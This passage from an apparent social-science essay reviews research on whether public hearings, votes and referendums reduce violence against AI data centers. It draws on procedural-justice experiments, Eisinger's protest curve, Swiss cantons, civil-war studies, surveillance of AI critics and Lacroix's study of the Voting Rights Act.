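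Uysal, Saavedra and Drury reviewed 37 studies of radical and violent collective action in *Beyond normative and non‐normative* (2024). Efficacy was one of five recurring themes, but the results on it were inconsistent. Together, the surveys give substitution weak support. People's beliefs about whether violence works and whether it is right seem to matter more than their beliefs about the alternatives.

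### Grievance removal

*Grievance removal* means that violence falls because the policy changed and the complaint disappeared. Residents gain influence, and decision-makers take account of their wishes by moving or shrinking the project. Lacroix calls this an indirect effect of giving people a vote and substitution a direct effect, and he explains how to tell them apart.

If grievance removal is at work, violence should fall mainly among people whose side won, and gradually, as new policies take effect. Peaceful protest should shrink too. If substitution is at work, violence should fall on all sides, mostly around elections, when votes matter most, and peaceful protest should continue because it helps win votes. Lacroix found that political violence halved in counties covered by the Voting Rights Act of 1965, and based on these differences he attributes the drop to substitution.

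For data centers, the most informative towns would be those that held an honest vote and approved the project. Opponents there have as strong a complaint as before, so something other than a resolved complaint must explain any drop in threats. A researcher could also look at towns whose councils refused a project without consulting anyone. If threats fell as much there as in towns that held a vote, the refusal explains the drop and the vote added little.

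A government can remove a grievance without giving people a say in the decision. If removing grievances is the main way to reduce violence, then a government that offers people a say but intends to build anyway should expect little reduction in violence from the offer.

### Procedural fairness

In the worked example, a binding vote protects the town only until the votes are counted. If the man's side loses, his odds of winning legally fall to zero, and violence is again worth +1. Something else then has to hold him back, most likely *procedural fairness*, the judgment that a decision was made fairly, regardless of whether one likes the result. A person who loses but thinks the process was fair may accept the decision, or at least keep some respect for the people who made it.

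The experiments on this began with what psychologists call voice, the chance to express an opinion to whoever decides. In *Voice, Control, and Procedural Justice*, Lind, Kanfer and Earley (1990) gave students a task and set a goal for how much of it to do. Some students could give their opinion before the experimenter set the goal, some only afterward, and others not at all. Those who spoke beforehand rated the procedure fairest, but those who spoke afterward still rated it fairer than those who never spoke, even though their opinions could not affect the goal. People seem to value being heard for its own sake as well as for the influence it might give them.

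People may not even have to speak to feel that a decision was made fairly. *Action or opportunity*, a thesis, describes an experiment that varied whether 100 undergraduates had an opportunity to voice their views. Having the opportunity predicted how fair they found the procedure, but using it did not. A public hearing might therefore reassure residents who never attend, as long as they know about it. The students were more likely to speak up when they thought it would make a difference, so low attendance at a hearing could mean either that people are content or that they have given up on being heard.

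These experiments took place in laboratories, where little was at stake, and measured opinions. *More Money, More Problems?* (Adhvaryu, Molina and Nyshadham, 2017) measured behavior at an Indian garment firm. After a scheduled wage rise, more workers quit, especially those whose raise was furthest from what they had expected. Just after the rise, the researchers had given randomly chosen workers a survey about job conditions, supervisors and overall satisfaction. Among these workers, the extra quitting almost disappeared. The survey didn't raise anyone's pay, so this is good evidence that voice alone can calm disappointed people, at least for a while. But quitting is a lawful and fairly common response to disappointment, and no experiment has tested whether a survey would also restrain the rare person who is considering violence.

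According to a review by Brockner and Wiesenfeld (1996), the outcome of a decision mostly shapes how satisfied people are with the result, while the procedure mostly shapes how they judge the institution behind it. The procedure also matters more when the outcome is bad. Residents who lose after a fair hearing should therefore dislike the data center just as much but think better of the council. They would make fewer threats against officials while continuing to oppose the project. Unlike substitution, this effect should also appear after an advisory hearing that did not change residents' odds of winning, and it should last after the decision is final.

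### Hopes raised and then disappointed

Voice can also make a bad outcome feel worse. *Distributive and Procedural Justice* (Folger, 1977) describes an experiment in which participants worked for someone who gave them an unfairly small share of the pay. Only some of them could tell him what they thought. Voice helped when the pay improved over several rounds, but when it stayed unfair, participants who had spoken up felt more unfairly treated than those who had never had the chance. Psychologists later called this the frustration effect.

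One explanation is that being heard raises people's hopes. Hildreth, Moore and Blader linked having a say to being too sure of getting what one wants, even when the other side has the same opportunity. After a hearing, the residents and the developer may therefore both think they have won the argument, though at least one of them is wrong.

Folger's result seems to contradict the results for the garment workers and for the students who felt better after speaking too late to affect the decision. People's expectations may explain the difference. Folger's participants spoke to a person who could have changed the next payment, then watched him ignore them. The garment workers answered a general survey about a raise the firm had already set, so few can have expected it to change. If this is right, an advisory channel does the most harm when officials present it as a way to influence the decision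 and then visibly disregard what people say. It would do less harm when officials say the main decision has been made and ask only about what remains. But this explanation draws on three quite different experiments that were not designed to be compared.

If disappointment leads to violence, threats should stay low while people wait for the result and rise once it goes against them. The angriest people would be those who had taken part and expected to win, whereas under substitution the danger comes from people who never thought taking part was worthwhile. Saline Township fits this pattern, because the board received its threats after its refusal had failed. So does the Indianapolis shooting, if the gunman had followed the hearings with any hope. Both also fit the simpler explanation that people get angry when they lose.

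### Isolating the violent from the moderate

A channel could also reduce violence by changing how the people around a potential attacker behave. Moderate opponents with a vote coming up have something to lose if someone on their side throws a firebomb, so they have a reason to condemn him, keep him out of their meetings and warn the police. He then loses recruits, approval and places to hide. This is how violence would hurt the campaign in the worked example, where the man who could take both routes was otherwise nearly indifferent.

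In *Committed Dis(s)idents*, Becker, Tausch and colleagues followed 98 students during the German protests against tuition fees. Students who took part in radical action afterward identified less with students in general, while their political identity grew stronger. Radical action can therefore isolate people even if moderates don't push them away. This isolation may limit their support, but it may also remove the friends who would have talked them out of something worse.

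If isolation works, moderates should change their behavior when a channel for participation opens, not only after an attack. They should condemn violence publicly more often, give the police more tips and express less approval of violence online, and the few remaining attackers should be acting alone. The existing cases don't show this order of events. The Indianapolis neighborhood group disavowed violence after the shooting, while other opponents of data centers applauded the shooting on Facebook.

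### Meetings that bring opponents together

A public hearing brings together people who had been angry on their own. They learn how many others agree, exchange phone numbers and come away thinking that they are strong as a group. Mostly this leads to petitions and lawsuits. But Lucarini and colleagues found in Chile that activists' belief in their group's power was associated with greater willingness both to break the rules and to act within them. A few people might also hear a neighbor shout something violent and conclude that the whole room feels that way.

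The effect of opponents meeting at a hearing shouldn't depend on what the council decides. Threats would begin to rise between the hearing and the decision, whereas disappointed hopes would produce them only after the decision. Towns that take comments in writing would see a smaller rise, since written comments inform the council just as well without introducing the commenters to each other. The comparison would be fairly easy to make if enough towns took only written comments, but it would have to allow for the fact that opponents often organize in response to rumors before any hearing.

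### Officials as visible targets

Open procedures let the public see who made a decision. Residents see the board members' faces, hear them speak and learn how each voted, and in a small town they probably know where the members live. When nobody is clearly responsible for a harm, as in Yannick Veilleux-Lepage's accountability gap, a hearing may give people someone to blame. It can also make residents think that five part-time board members control a project when the outcome depends on a developer, a court or a state agency.

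In that case threats would probably go to the officials who chair meetings, explain decisions and have their votes reported, whichever way they voted. People with as much power but less exposure, such as state regulators or company lawyers, would probably receive fewer. If disappointment were the cause, threats would instead go to whoever the losing side thought had betrayed it. A referendum should reduce officials' exposure, since ballots are secret and no single voter decides the outcome, but officials who set its terms or campaign in it would remain visible.

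The same openness lets voters hold officials to account, so secrecy is a poor remedy. Residents who learn of a project only after the council has approved it also tend to blame the council, and they complain that it hid something.

### Counter-mobilization by those who lose influence

Any channel that gives outsiders more influence takes some from the people who had it before. Lacroix describes how former elites may use violence to make up for lost legal power, but may also block change peacefully. In disputes over data centers, the people who lose influence are developers, landowners who hoped to sell, unions that expected construction work, and residents who wanted the tax revenue. Most of them have money or lawyers and little to gain from violence. In the worked example, they already have good odds of succeeding by legal means.

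Counter-mobilization should be easy to recognize, because the backlash would come from a project's supporters after its opponents had won. The death threat in Marshall, Michigan, fits that timing, since it came nine days after the moratorium, but nobody knows which side the sender was on.

The peaceful version is better documented, as in the lawsuit over Saline's refusal. A company can also ask the state legislature to take zoning decisions away from towns, a step known as *pre-emption*. Both responses are lawful, but they change what opponents can expect from local decision-making. In the example, a man who thought he had a 20 percent chance of winning would not campaign once he believed that a court or legislature would reverse nine out of ten local victories. His odds would be back at 2 percent, and he would again compare them with the odds of succeeding through violence.

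## Protest and violence where government is half open

Government is *half open* when it gives people some access or some hope of influence but responds slowly or only in part. An example is a town whose residents can block a data center, only to be overruled by a court or a state legislature. Research on protest gives some reason to expect more unrest in such places than in places with no access at all, so a little participation may not calm people.

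This research, called political opportunity theory, starts from the premise that a group's grievances, money and members don't fully explain what it does, because the same group will act differently under different governments. The *political opportunity structure* is the set of features of a political system that make it easier or harder for a group to get results by acting together, such as how the city elects its council, how officials have answered earlier demands, and whether the police tolerate marches. *Protest and Political Opportunities* (Meyer, 2004) reviewed three decades of this work and traced the first explicit use of the idea to Peter Eisinger, a political scientist who compared American cities in the late 1960s.

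### Eisinger's curve

Eisinger (1972), in *The Conditions of Protest Behavior in American Cities*, compared two hypotheses about where people protest. The first is that protest comes from frustration, so it should be most common in the most closed cities. The second is that protest comes from impatience, so it should be most common in partly open cities and less common at both extremes. On this view, people in very closed cities give up because protest is punished or ignored, and people in very open cities have their needs met before they protest. In a partly open city, a group that has begun to gain influence can see that officials will respond to pressure and that much remains unfair. Change comes more slowly than the group hopes, and waiting becomes intolerable.

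To test this, he drew a random sample of cities of 100,000 to one million people and ended up with 43 whose newspapers he could get on microfilm. His assistants read each paper from May to October 1968 and recorded every protest by two or more people against local government. They left out campus and antiwar protests, riots, shootings and threats of violence. They found 120 protests, including 11 in Milwaukee and none in five of the cities. Among the protests for which the paper gave the protesters' race, about half involved only Black residents. Schools were the most common target.

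Eisinger then correlated the number of protests with features of each city. A correlation of 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one.

| Feature of the city | Open or closed? | Correlation with protest |
|---|---|---|
| Elected mayor instead of an appointed manager | Open | 0.35 |
| Black share of the council close to the Black share of the population | Open | 0.30 (Black protest only) |
| Few managers, proprietors and officials in the workforce | Closed, since fewer people hold the skills that bring power | 0.30 |
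| High crime rate | Closed, as a sign of a government too weak to act | 0.34 |
| Council members elected by ward | Open | About 0 |

Protest was more common in cities with certain open features and in cities with certain closed ones, which Eisinger read as support for the curve. It was especially common where a city had a mayor but elected its council citywide. A mayor has to please voters, which gives a minority some leverage, but citywide elections make it hard for that minority to win a council seat.

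Officials met or spoke with the protesters in 58 percent of cases but made concessions in only 15 percent.

The evidence for the curve is thinner than its fame suggests. Type of executive, type of council election and partisanship together explained 17 percent of the variation in protest between cities, and Eisinger called the relationship mild. His theory also concerns change, but he measured each city only once. His data therefore can't distinguish a city that had been half open for thirty years from one that had just begun to open, though only the second should have had rising hopes. Nearly every city has some open and some closed features, which makes the theory hard to refute. Eisinger also doubted that any American city was fully open, so the end of the curve where protest becomes unnecessary was a guess.

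Later tests were no more favorable to the theory. Meyer lists eleven studies that tested it against rival explanations, of which five supported it, four went against it and two were mixed. Jeff Goodwin had a team review a hundred books on social movements for signs of widening opportunity, such as better access, divided elites or less repression. The team found at least one sign in only 59 of them, although its members often disagreed about how to code a case. The results are unclear partly because researchers define opportunity differently. Some count only elections and formal rules, while others include threats, which can lead people to protest when their chances of winning are worst.

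Meyer suggests that established groups, such as middle-class environmentalists, protest when they lose the access they are used to, while marginal groups protest when they first gain some. If so, homeowners who know their council members would protest more when officials shut them out of a data center decision, and a group that nobody has ever consulted might protest more when officials first ask for its views. The same new procedure could then reduce protest by one group and increase it by the other.

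*Conceptualizing Political Opportunity* (Meyer and Minkoff 2004) adds that a government can be open in general but closed on a particular issue, or open to only some kinds of participation. Saline Township, for example, allowed speeches but not a referendum. A researcher scoring Michigan townships for openness would have to decide which of the two to count, and that choice might determine the result.

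### Whether violence follows the same curve

Eisinger did not think his curve applied to violence. He argued that protesters weigh costs and benefits. They use other people's fear of disorder but don't admit to doing so, because if they made an open threat, they would lose their legality and officials could talk about their tactics instead of their complaint. Violent actors make the threat explicit and have "essentially thrown cost considerations to the winds". He reasoned that two such different forms of action are unlikely to share their causes.

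Bryan Downes and Seymour Spilerman each found that the 1960s riots in Black neighborhoods were related to little except the size of a city's Black population. Spilerman attributed them to national forces, such as wavering federal policy, growing Black consciousness and television. Detroit and New Haven both had riots despite their reputations as model cities. In Eisinger's data, all but seven of the 120 protests were peaceful, and cities with riots had only slightly more protests than others, a difference that could be due to chance.

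Meyer, both alone and with Minkoff, later described Eisinger's study as an explanation of riots, though Eisinger's newspaper readers had instructions to leave riots out. Someone who knew the study only from these summaries would take it as evidence that half-open governments cause violence, which is close to the opposite of what Eisinger believed.

Eisinger overstated his point that violent people do not weigh their odds, which, if true, would make them unlikely to switch to peaceful participation when it became available. A rioter in a crowd of thousands runs a small risk of arrest, and someone who sends a council member an anonymous threat has plainly thought about the risks.

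The best evidence against Eisinger comes from Joel Lieske's 1978 article *The Conditions of Racial Violence in American Cities*, which used newspaper accounts of 334 racial disorders in 119 cities between 1967 and 1969. Lieske tested whether rioting came from the disorganized surroundings of people on the margins of society or from a closed and unresponsive political system, and he found some support for both. He then proposed a curve linking racial violence to how far a city's Black residents had developed politically. Local politics therefore seems to matter, and Lieske measured violence itself, in almost three times as many cities as Eisinger had.

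The disagreement may be smaller than it looks, because a national event can determine when violence breaks out while local conditions help determine where. Lieske's period includes the wave of riots that followed the murder of Martin Luther King in April 1968. Still, a single cross-section of cities can't show that opening a city's politics would have prevented a riot there, and the two research traditions disagree about whether local politics mattered at all after accounting for population.

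Eisinger's distinction is useful for disputes over AI, even if it is too sharp. A protest against a rezoning has a local target and a local remedy. Fear of human extinction is unrelated to one town's zoning, just as the King assassination was unrelated to one city's form of government, so a better hearing in Indiana would not address that fear.

### More participation, in gentler forms

Comparisons between countries suggest that openness changes the form of opposition more than the amount. Meyer describes a study by Hanspeter Kriesi and colleagues of social movements in France, Germany, the Netherlands and Switzerland. Relative to population, the Swiss were by far the most active, but mostly through conventional participation and membership in organizations. The French had the fewest protests and the fewest members, but the most confrontational and violent action, which declined when the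 left was in power. The four countries differ in many ways besides their institutions, so this is suggestive at best. It fits the possibility that giving the public a say over AI would increase opposition while reducing violence.

Sidney Tarrow's study of protest in Italy from 1965 to 1975 found that government openings made it easier to take part, and groups such as workers, students and religious reformers mobilized one after another. As the wave receded, many activists moved into ordinary politics and moderated their demands, while a few turned to more extreme violence. In a dispute over data centers, a count of peaceful participants would miss a similar violent minority.

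### Swiss cantons with more direct democracy

Switzerland also provides the most direct test of whether binding channels reduce protest. Its 26 cantons (member states) share a national government but differ in how easily citizens can force a vote on a law or a spending decision. Fatke and Freitag (2012) compare two hypotheses in *Direct Democracy*. Votes might reduce protest because people who can decide an issue by ballot don't need to demonstrate, or they might increase it because campaigns teach people about politics, introduce them to allies and give them a reason to march.

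A study of Swiss cantons used a telephone survey of 5,891 people, taken just after the national election of October 2003, that asked whether they had attended a demonstration in the past five years. It matched the answers to an index that scores each canton from 1 to 6 on how many signatures a vote requires, how long citizens have to collect them, and how much the canton can spend before citizens may demand a referendum. Geneva scored lowest, at 1.75, and Glarus highest, at 5.70.

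Fatke and Freitag's results support the view that direct democracy acts as a safety valve for protest. For an otherwise average person, the predicted chance of having attended a demonstration was 18.5 percent in the Swiss canton with the least direct democracy and 6.5 percent in the canton with the most. When they replaced the index of direct democracy with the number of votes each canton held per year, the difference was almost the same, 18.1 versus 6.6 percent. They controlled for age, education, ideology, union membership, income, urbanization and distance from the cities where most large protests take place, and the result held when they dropped any single canton.

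This is still a correlation, and the pair call their results "only suggestive and explorative". The German-speaking cantons generally have more direct democracy than the French- and Italian-speaking ones, and the two groups have different ideas of what politics is for. The statistical model adjusts for language, but it has little data for doing so, with 26 cantons and six canton-level controls. The survey reached fewer than 40 people in nine cantons. Some cantons also don't fit the pattern. Basel-Country, for example, scored 5.52, near the top of the index, yet about a fifth of its respondents had demonstrated.

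It is also uncertain how direct democracy might reduce protest. It may give people a substitute for protest, or it may lead to laws that remove their grievances. Fatke and Freitag tested the second explanation by checking whether cantons with more direct democracy did more to recognize religious minorities, and found no significant link. This test was narrow, since most protests have nothing to do with religious minorities. People in these cantons did vote more often in referendums, which fits the first explanation.

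Two further limits matter more for AI. The survey covered demonstrations but not threats or attacks, and the Swiss have practiced direct democracy for generations in a political culture that prizes consensus. Fatke and Freitag warn that introducing it elsewhere could, at least at first, increase protest, an effect they did not find in Switzerland. A Michigan township holding its first referendum on a data center is much more like that case than like Glarus.

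### Partly democratic states and civil war

Political scientists have found a similar curve for civil war, on a far larger scale. In *Toward a Democratic Civil Peace?* (2001), Håvard Hegre, Tanja Ellingsen and colleagues found that civil wars between 1816 and 1992 broke out most often in states between dictatorship and democracy. Their explanation resembles Eisinger's. A harsh dictatorship makes rebellion too dangerous to organize, and a full democracy gives people other ways to get what they want. A regime in the middle leaves people enough room to organize but too little to achieve their aims. Newly changed regimes were also at greater risk, but regimes in the middle remained at greater risk even after they had had time to settle.

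Most such research measured democracy with the Polity index, which runs from −10 for the most complete autocracy to +10 for the most complete democracy. James Vreeland objected in *The Effect of Political Regime on Civil War* (2008) that some of the index's points depend on how citizens take part in politics. Coders may classify a country's political competition as factional because rival groups are fighting. Such a country earns fewer points than a competitive democracy but avoids the deductions of a dictatorship that suppresses all opposition, so its score moves toward the middle. Some countries may therefore count as partly democratic *because* they are at war, and the curve would follow from the scoring. When Vreeland removed the affected components and reran the analysis, the relationship disappeared.

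His objection also applies to *A Global Model for Forecasting Political Instability* (2010), in which Jack Goldstone and colleagues found the highest risk of instability in partial democracies with factional politics, because they took their measure of factionalism from the same index. In *Is There More Violence in the Middle?* (2018), Zachary Jones and Yonatan Lupu noted that more than 100 studies had looked for the curve without settling the matter, and that most had assumed its shape in advance. Jones and Lupu used a method that lets the data determine the shape, and found the curve most consistently for minor civil conflicts and not at all for state repression.

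Partly democratic states probably have more low-level armed conflict, but the evidence that they have more full civil wars depends heavily on how one measures democracy. These findings don't transfer easily to a county commission. No two governments in the United States differ by ten points on the Polity scale, and the violence over AI so far consists of threats and a handful of attacks by individuals, which don't require an organized armed group. Vreeland's warning does apply, however. If researchers rate a town's process as "half open" partly because its meetings ended in shouting and police escorts, they will find more trouble in half-open towns partly because they used that trouble to assign the rating.

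### What repression does to dissent

If half-open systems see the most unrest, a government could try to reduce it by becoming more closed, narrowing access and policing opponents harder. Eisinger expected official violence either to provoke violence in return or to make people withdraw from public protest. Decades of research have confirmed that both happen but have not settled when each does.

Christian Davenport's review, *State Repression and Political Order* (2007), reports that governments consistently respond to dissent with repression. Studies disagree about how that repression affects later dissent, with some finding that it reduces dissent, some that it increases it, and some that it has no effect.

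Mark Lichbach's *Deterrence or Escalation?* (1987) argues that dissidents shift between peaceful and violent tactics as the state makes each harder or riskier to use. Repression of peaceful tactics should therefore reduce peaceful protest and increase violence, so whether dissent seems to go up or down depends on which kind the researcher counts. Lichbach also argued that inconsistency is the worst policy, since a government that concedes one month and cracks down the next both rewards the opposition and angers it. Will Moore's *Repression and Dissent* (1998) tested the argument about switching tactics on sequences of events in Peru and Sri Lanka. It found that dissidents turned to violence when the state repressed peaceful action and to peaceful action when it repressed violence.

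In the earlier example of substitution, with a binding vote, campaigning was worth 20 − 3 = +17 to the invented man and violence was worth +1. Suppose he learns that the police keep files on people who campaign, and he fears for his job. If that raises the cost of campaigning to 25, campaigning is worth 20 − 25 = −5, and violence is again his best option. If the police also get better at catching attackers, and the cost of violence rises from 4 to 6, violence is worth 5 − 6 = −1, and he does neither. If the police had targeted only violence, he would have kept campaigning, which was worth +17.

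Evidence on violent groups leans against broad crackdowns. In *The Impact of British Counterterrorist Strategies on Political Violence in Northern Ireland* (2009), Gary LaFree, Laura Dugan and Raven Korte studied six British measures against militants between 1969 and 1992. Only one, a large military operation in 1972 called Operation Motorman, preceded a clear fall in attacks, and they found more support for backlash than for deterrence. The size of the effect tells us little about American opponents of data centers, who have no organized armed movement with popular support like the one in Northern Ireland. The backlash mechanism, in which force against a whole community turns bystanders into recruits, also depends on that community feeling targeted.

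### Agencies that watch critics of AI

In the United States, the closest thing to such a policy on AI is surveillance. WIRED's *US Law Enforcement Warns of ‘Anti-Tech Extremism’ as AI Hatred Grows* drew on more than 1,000 pages of unpublished reports from the Department of Homeland Security, the FBI and fusion centers, where federal, state and local police share intelligence. It reported that the agencies had begun to treat "anti-tech extremism" as an emerging threat, following a presidential memorandum on domestic terrorism known as NSPM-7.

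The agencies' reasons vary. A New York bureau, which Computing's *US agencies cite 'anti-tech extremism' amid AI backlash* places in the city government, expected AI to cause large protests within five years, some of which could "devolve into civil unrest" and violence. A fusion center in western Pennsylvania cited data centers' importance to the national economy and listed foreign states, criminals and environmental extremists among those who might attack them. Tom's Hardware's *Leaks reveal US authorities concerned about the rise of ‘anti-tech extremists’* quotes both, along with Spencer Reynolds, a lawyer at the NAACP Legal Defense Fund, who said the reports continue a long tradition of treating protest, or just strong opinions, as a precursor to violence.

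The Philadelphia bulletin shows in most detail what the agencies look for. The city's fusion center produced it on December 4, 2025, four months before the attacks in Indianapolis and San Francisco, and used the FBI's term "domestic violent extremists". Some of its material is worrying. Social media users had discussed burning data centers down or visiting them with explosives, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Philly police said anti-AI posts on social media suggest data centers*. Other material is much weaker evidence of a threat. The Intercept's *Philly Cops Admit That They’re Tracking “First Amendment Activity” Critical of AI* describes a blog post that called for a "Butlerian Jihad", a revolt against thinking machines in the novel *Dune*. The post included a cartoon of an old computer stuck full of arrows but named no target.

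The bulletin's list of warning signs is the bigger problem. It includes small acts of vandalism, but also calls to boycott data centers, "disruptive First Amendment activity" and "extensive criticism of higher utility bills". Abrams had urged police to separate violent intent from peaceful opposition, and these indicators do not do that. If seven in ten adults in a region of 4 million adults opposed a nearby data center, as in the national polls, there would be 2.8 million opponents. If ten of them were planning an attack, an officer who started from opposition alone would have to look at 280,000 people for each attacker. Looking only at opponents who complain about electricity bills would barely narrow the search.

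Sergeant Eric Gripp, a police spokesman, said that such assessments provide "situational awareness" and do not characterize lawful activity as criminal. That is a fair description of a bulletin. Officers who read it learn that some people online want to burn data centers down, which was true and turned out to matter. Police need to know this, and most of what the center read was public. Paul Hetznecker, a civil rights lawyer in Philadelphia, worries that police will next look harder at residents with ordinary complaints, and that those residents will grow wary of making them. There is a precedent in Pennsylvania, where the governor apologized in 2010 after the state's homeland security office paid a private firm for reports on activists, including opponents of fracking.

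Senior officials have drawn the line less carefully in public statements. In September 2026 President Trump wrote of a "SICK conspiracy going on against AI and Data Centers", which he said pleased only China, and warned "Treasonists" and "Traitors" to beware. The same month, the Justice Department warned that anyone, citizen or not, who furthers a foreign power's goals through public activity, including demonstrations, must notify the government or risk prosecution. Klippenstein (2026), in *Feds Target AI Critics As "Foreign Agents"*, interprets the department's warning as aimed at opponents of AI. The warning does not mention particular protests, so this is an inference from its timing, though Senator Tom Cotton had asked the department in June to investigate Chinese influence over opposition to data centers. Rogelberg found little evidence of such influence.

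Boguslaw (2026), in *AI Seeks Government-Sanctioned Spying on Dissenters*, reported in November that AI groups had spent months lobbying to have AI designated critical infrastructure, as dams, nuclear plants and hospitals already are. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, supports this, arguing that AI now runs through almost every other critical sector. Boguslaw's unnamed sources say the main effect of the designation would be more surveillance of individual critics, because companies and federal agencies could share more information about them.

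None of these reports contains evidence on whether the monitoring has deterred an attacker or driven a peaceful critic toward violence. Lichbach's argument suggests looking for harm in cases where a resident goes to a hearing at the council's invitation, then reads that the police count her kind of complaint as a warning sign, and hears from the Justice Department that a demonstration might require her to register. Each agency may have a defensible reason, but to her they are one government that asks for her opinion and keeps a record of it, and she cannot tell which part of it she is dealing with.

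## What happened to violence when people gained the vote

Studies of partly open governments mostly compare places as they are, so they can't show what happens when a government opens a channel for participation that had been closed. The Voting Rights Act of 1965, which opened elections to Black voters across much of the American South, comes closer to an experiment because its strictest rules applied to some counties but not to similar ones across a border. Lacroix, an economist, used that border to measure the Act's effect on political violence.

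In 1956, only about 1.2 million Black citizens were registered to vote in the eleven southern states, a quarter of those old enough, compared with about 60 percent of white citizens, according to *Sixty Years of the Voting Rights Act* (Bernini, Facchini and colleagues, 2024). Black men had held a constitutional right to vote since 1870. Southern states got around it with poll taxes and literacy tests, and registrars used the tests to turn away educated Black applicants while registering illiterate white ones.

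### Which counties the Act covered

Congress expected a court challenge if it named the worst states, so it wrote a general formula. The Act's special provisions covered a place if it used a literacy test or a similar device to limit registration and fewer than half of its adults had registered or voted in the presidential election of November 1964. If a state as a whole met both conditions, every county in it was covered, including those with high turnout. The formula covered only seven of the 21 states with such tests: Alabama, Georgia, Louisiana, Mississippi, South Carolina, Virginia and part of North Carolina.

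In covered places, officials had to drop the tests and get federal approval for any change in voting rules, and Washington could send examiners to register voters. By October 1965 the examiners had registered 56,789 Black citizens. Average turnout in covered counties rose from 44 percent in 1964 to 55 percent in 1968, while in the rest of the country it fell from 67 to 66 percent.

The formula is useful to researchers because it did not depend on violence. Two counties on either side of a state line could have similar histories, and on average such counties had the same level and trend of violence before 1965, but only one got the federal examiners.

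### Comparing neighbors before and after

Lacroix counted violent events from August 1960 to August 1970, five years on each side of the Act, in the 731 counties within 100 kilometers of the border. His data came from a Stanford project that recorded collective action reported in the daily *New York Times*. He kept events in which groups with a political purpose hurt people or destroyed property. The data leave out violence by the police and other officials. Only 102 of the counties had any such events in the decade, 318 in total, and only those counties can show a change. Segregation was the issue in 277 of the events, which were about equally often on behalf of its defenders and its opponents. Fewer than ten people took part in 109 of the 318.

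His method, *difference-in-differences*, compares changes instead of levels. In an invented example, covered counties had 20 violent events before the Act and 18 after it, while their neighbors went from 20 to 40. Without the Act, violence in the covered counties would probably have doubled too. Instead it fell to 0.9 times its earlier level, and dividing 0.9 by the neighbors' 2 gives an *incidence rate ratio* of 0.45. A ratio of 1 would mean that the Act made no difference, and 0.45 means 55 percent less violence than expected from the neighbors' trend.

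Lacroix's ratio for violent incidents was 0.45. For new waves of violence, meaning a month with violence after a month without any, it was 0.41, which he also expresses as four new waves in covered counties for every ten in the others.

The estimate is imprecise. Based on the statistics Lacroix reports, the true ratio for incidents probably lies between 0.22 and 0.93, so the Act may have prevented more than three quarters of the violence or less than a tenth. The estimate also depends on which counties are compared. The ratio was 0.17 when Lacroix compared covered counties with the whole country, and it rose to 0.37, 0.44 and 0.45 as he narrowed the band to 200, 150 and 100 kilometers. Much of the national contrast was therefore not due to the Act. The fall looks even larger within North Carolina, where covered and uncovered counties shared a state government, but there were so few events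 that he advises caution.

He also tested false start dates for the Act. Starts in 1962, 1963 and 1964 showed no significant effect, as expected if the Act was the cause, though the ratios for 1963 and 1964 (0.55 and 0.59) were not far from the ratio for the true date. A 1967 start gave a ratio of 0.27, a stronger effect than the true date gave, which suggests that the change came well after the law.

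### Why Lacroix credits substitution

Lacroix attributes most of the fall in violence to substitution and little to grievance removal. His first reason is that violence fell on both sides. The Act pleased opponents of segregation, but the defenders of segregation had lost, so better policy can't explain why they became less violent too. His second reason is timing. The table gives his incidence rate ratios for the periods before and after the November 1968 presidential election.

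| Period | All violence | By defenders of segregation | By opponents of segregation |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 1965 to November 1967 | 0.72, not significant | 1.21, not significant | 0.85, not significant |
| November 1967 to November 1968 | 0.25 | 0.14, not significant | 0.23 |
| November 1968 to August 1970 | 0.29 | 0.16 | 0.47, not significant |

Before the 1964 election, violence surged in counties on both sides of the border. Before the 1968 election, it surged only in the uncovered counties. Lacroix infers that people in the covered counties were putting their effort into the campaign.

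In the election, coverage raised the vote for George Wallace, the segregationist former governor of Alabama, by almost seven points in counties near the border. Nearly all of that gain came at Richard Nixon's expense, and coverage had no detectable effect on the Democrat's vote. In a short summary of the study, Lacroix adds that violence fell most in the covered counties where turnout rose most. It fell no more in covered counties where redistribution or election results had changed than in those where they had not. The fall was also confined to events with fewer than 100 participants, such as bombings, arson and shootings. Lacroix attributes small events to committed, calculating activists and sees large ones as a sign of widespread anger, so a fall in small events alone suggests a change of tactics.

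The case is good, but the table doesn't fit it perfectly. Substitution should be strongest when there is a vote to win, but violence by defenders of segregation fell significantly only after the election, when campaigning had stopped. Violence in general also stayed almost as low in the two years after the election as in the year before it. And the Act had no clear effect for more than two years after August 1965, so someone studying it in the fall of 1967 would have concluded that the vote does not reduce violence.

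The period of the sharpest fall includes the riots that followed Martin Luther King's murder in April 1968. Memphis, where King died, and Washington, which had some of the worst riots, both lie just across the line from covered states, so the uncovered side may have had more violence for reasons unrelated to voting. Lacroix answers that he adjusted for events that affected the whole region in a given month. More convincingly, the ratio stayed near 0.4 when he counted only small events or when he dropped counties with several large ones.

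A harder problem is that the Act put federal officials into covered counties as well as giving people the vote. A man planning to burn down a church there in 1968 may have stayed home because he was afraid of the officials. In that case the violent route became less attractive, whereas substitution means that the legal route became more attractive. Lacroix's account contains some of both, since he argues that intimidating Black voters stopped working once there were too many to frighten and once federal examiners could register them anyway. Covered counties got the vote and the examiners together, so comparing them with their neighbors can't separate the effects of the two.

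### What did not fall

The vote reduced bombings, but peaceful protests continued to turn violent. In the covered counties, a peaceful protest in one month predicted violence in the next more strongly after the Act than before. Lacroix attributes this to a drop in planned violence, which meant that more of the remaining violence came from demonstrations that got out of hand. Events with 100 or more participants did not become rarer either.

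Peaceful protest may have declined. By one measure it was 42 percent lower than the neighbors' experience would predict, a borderline statistically significant result, and by another it was 27 percent lower, which could be chance. Neither result is strong, but substitution should have left protest unchanged.

These findings all depend on reports in the *New York Times*, which printed what its editors thought would interest a national audience and must have missed many fires and beatings in small towns. If it missed them at a steady rate, the results would not be distorted, because the method compares each county with its own past. But if reporters left Alabama for the northern cities after 1965, for instance, violence in covered counties would seem to fall when only the reporting had. Lacroix thinks it more likely that the paper reported on covered counties more closely after the Act, which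 would make the real fall larger than his estimate, but he does not test this.

The data also do not cover anonymous threats and mostly record acts by more than one person, so they would probably omit a lone gunman who fired at a councilman's house over a building project.

### White voters registered too

The Act also brought white voters to the polls. In *Black Empowerment and Whites' Backlash*, Bernini, Facchini and colleagues (2022) collected voter registration by race for southern counties between 1956 and 1980, the first such data for the whole region. They compared counties the Act covered with those it did not, according to the Black share of the population in 1960, because they expected the Act to matter most where that share was large.

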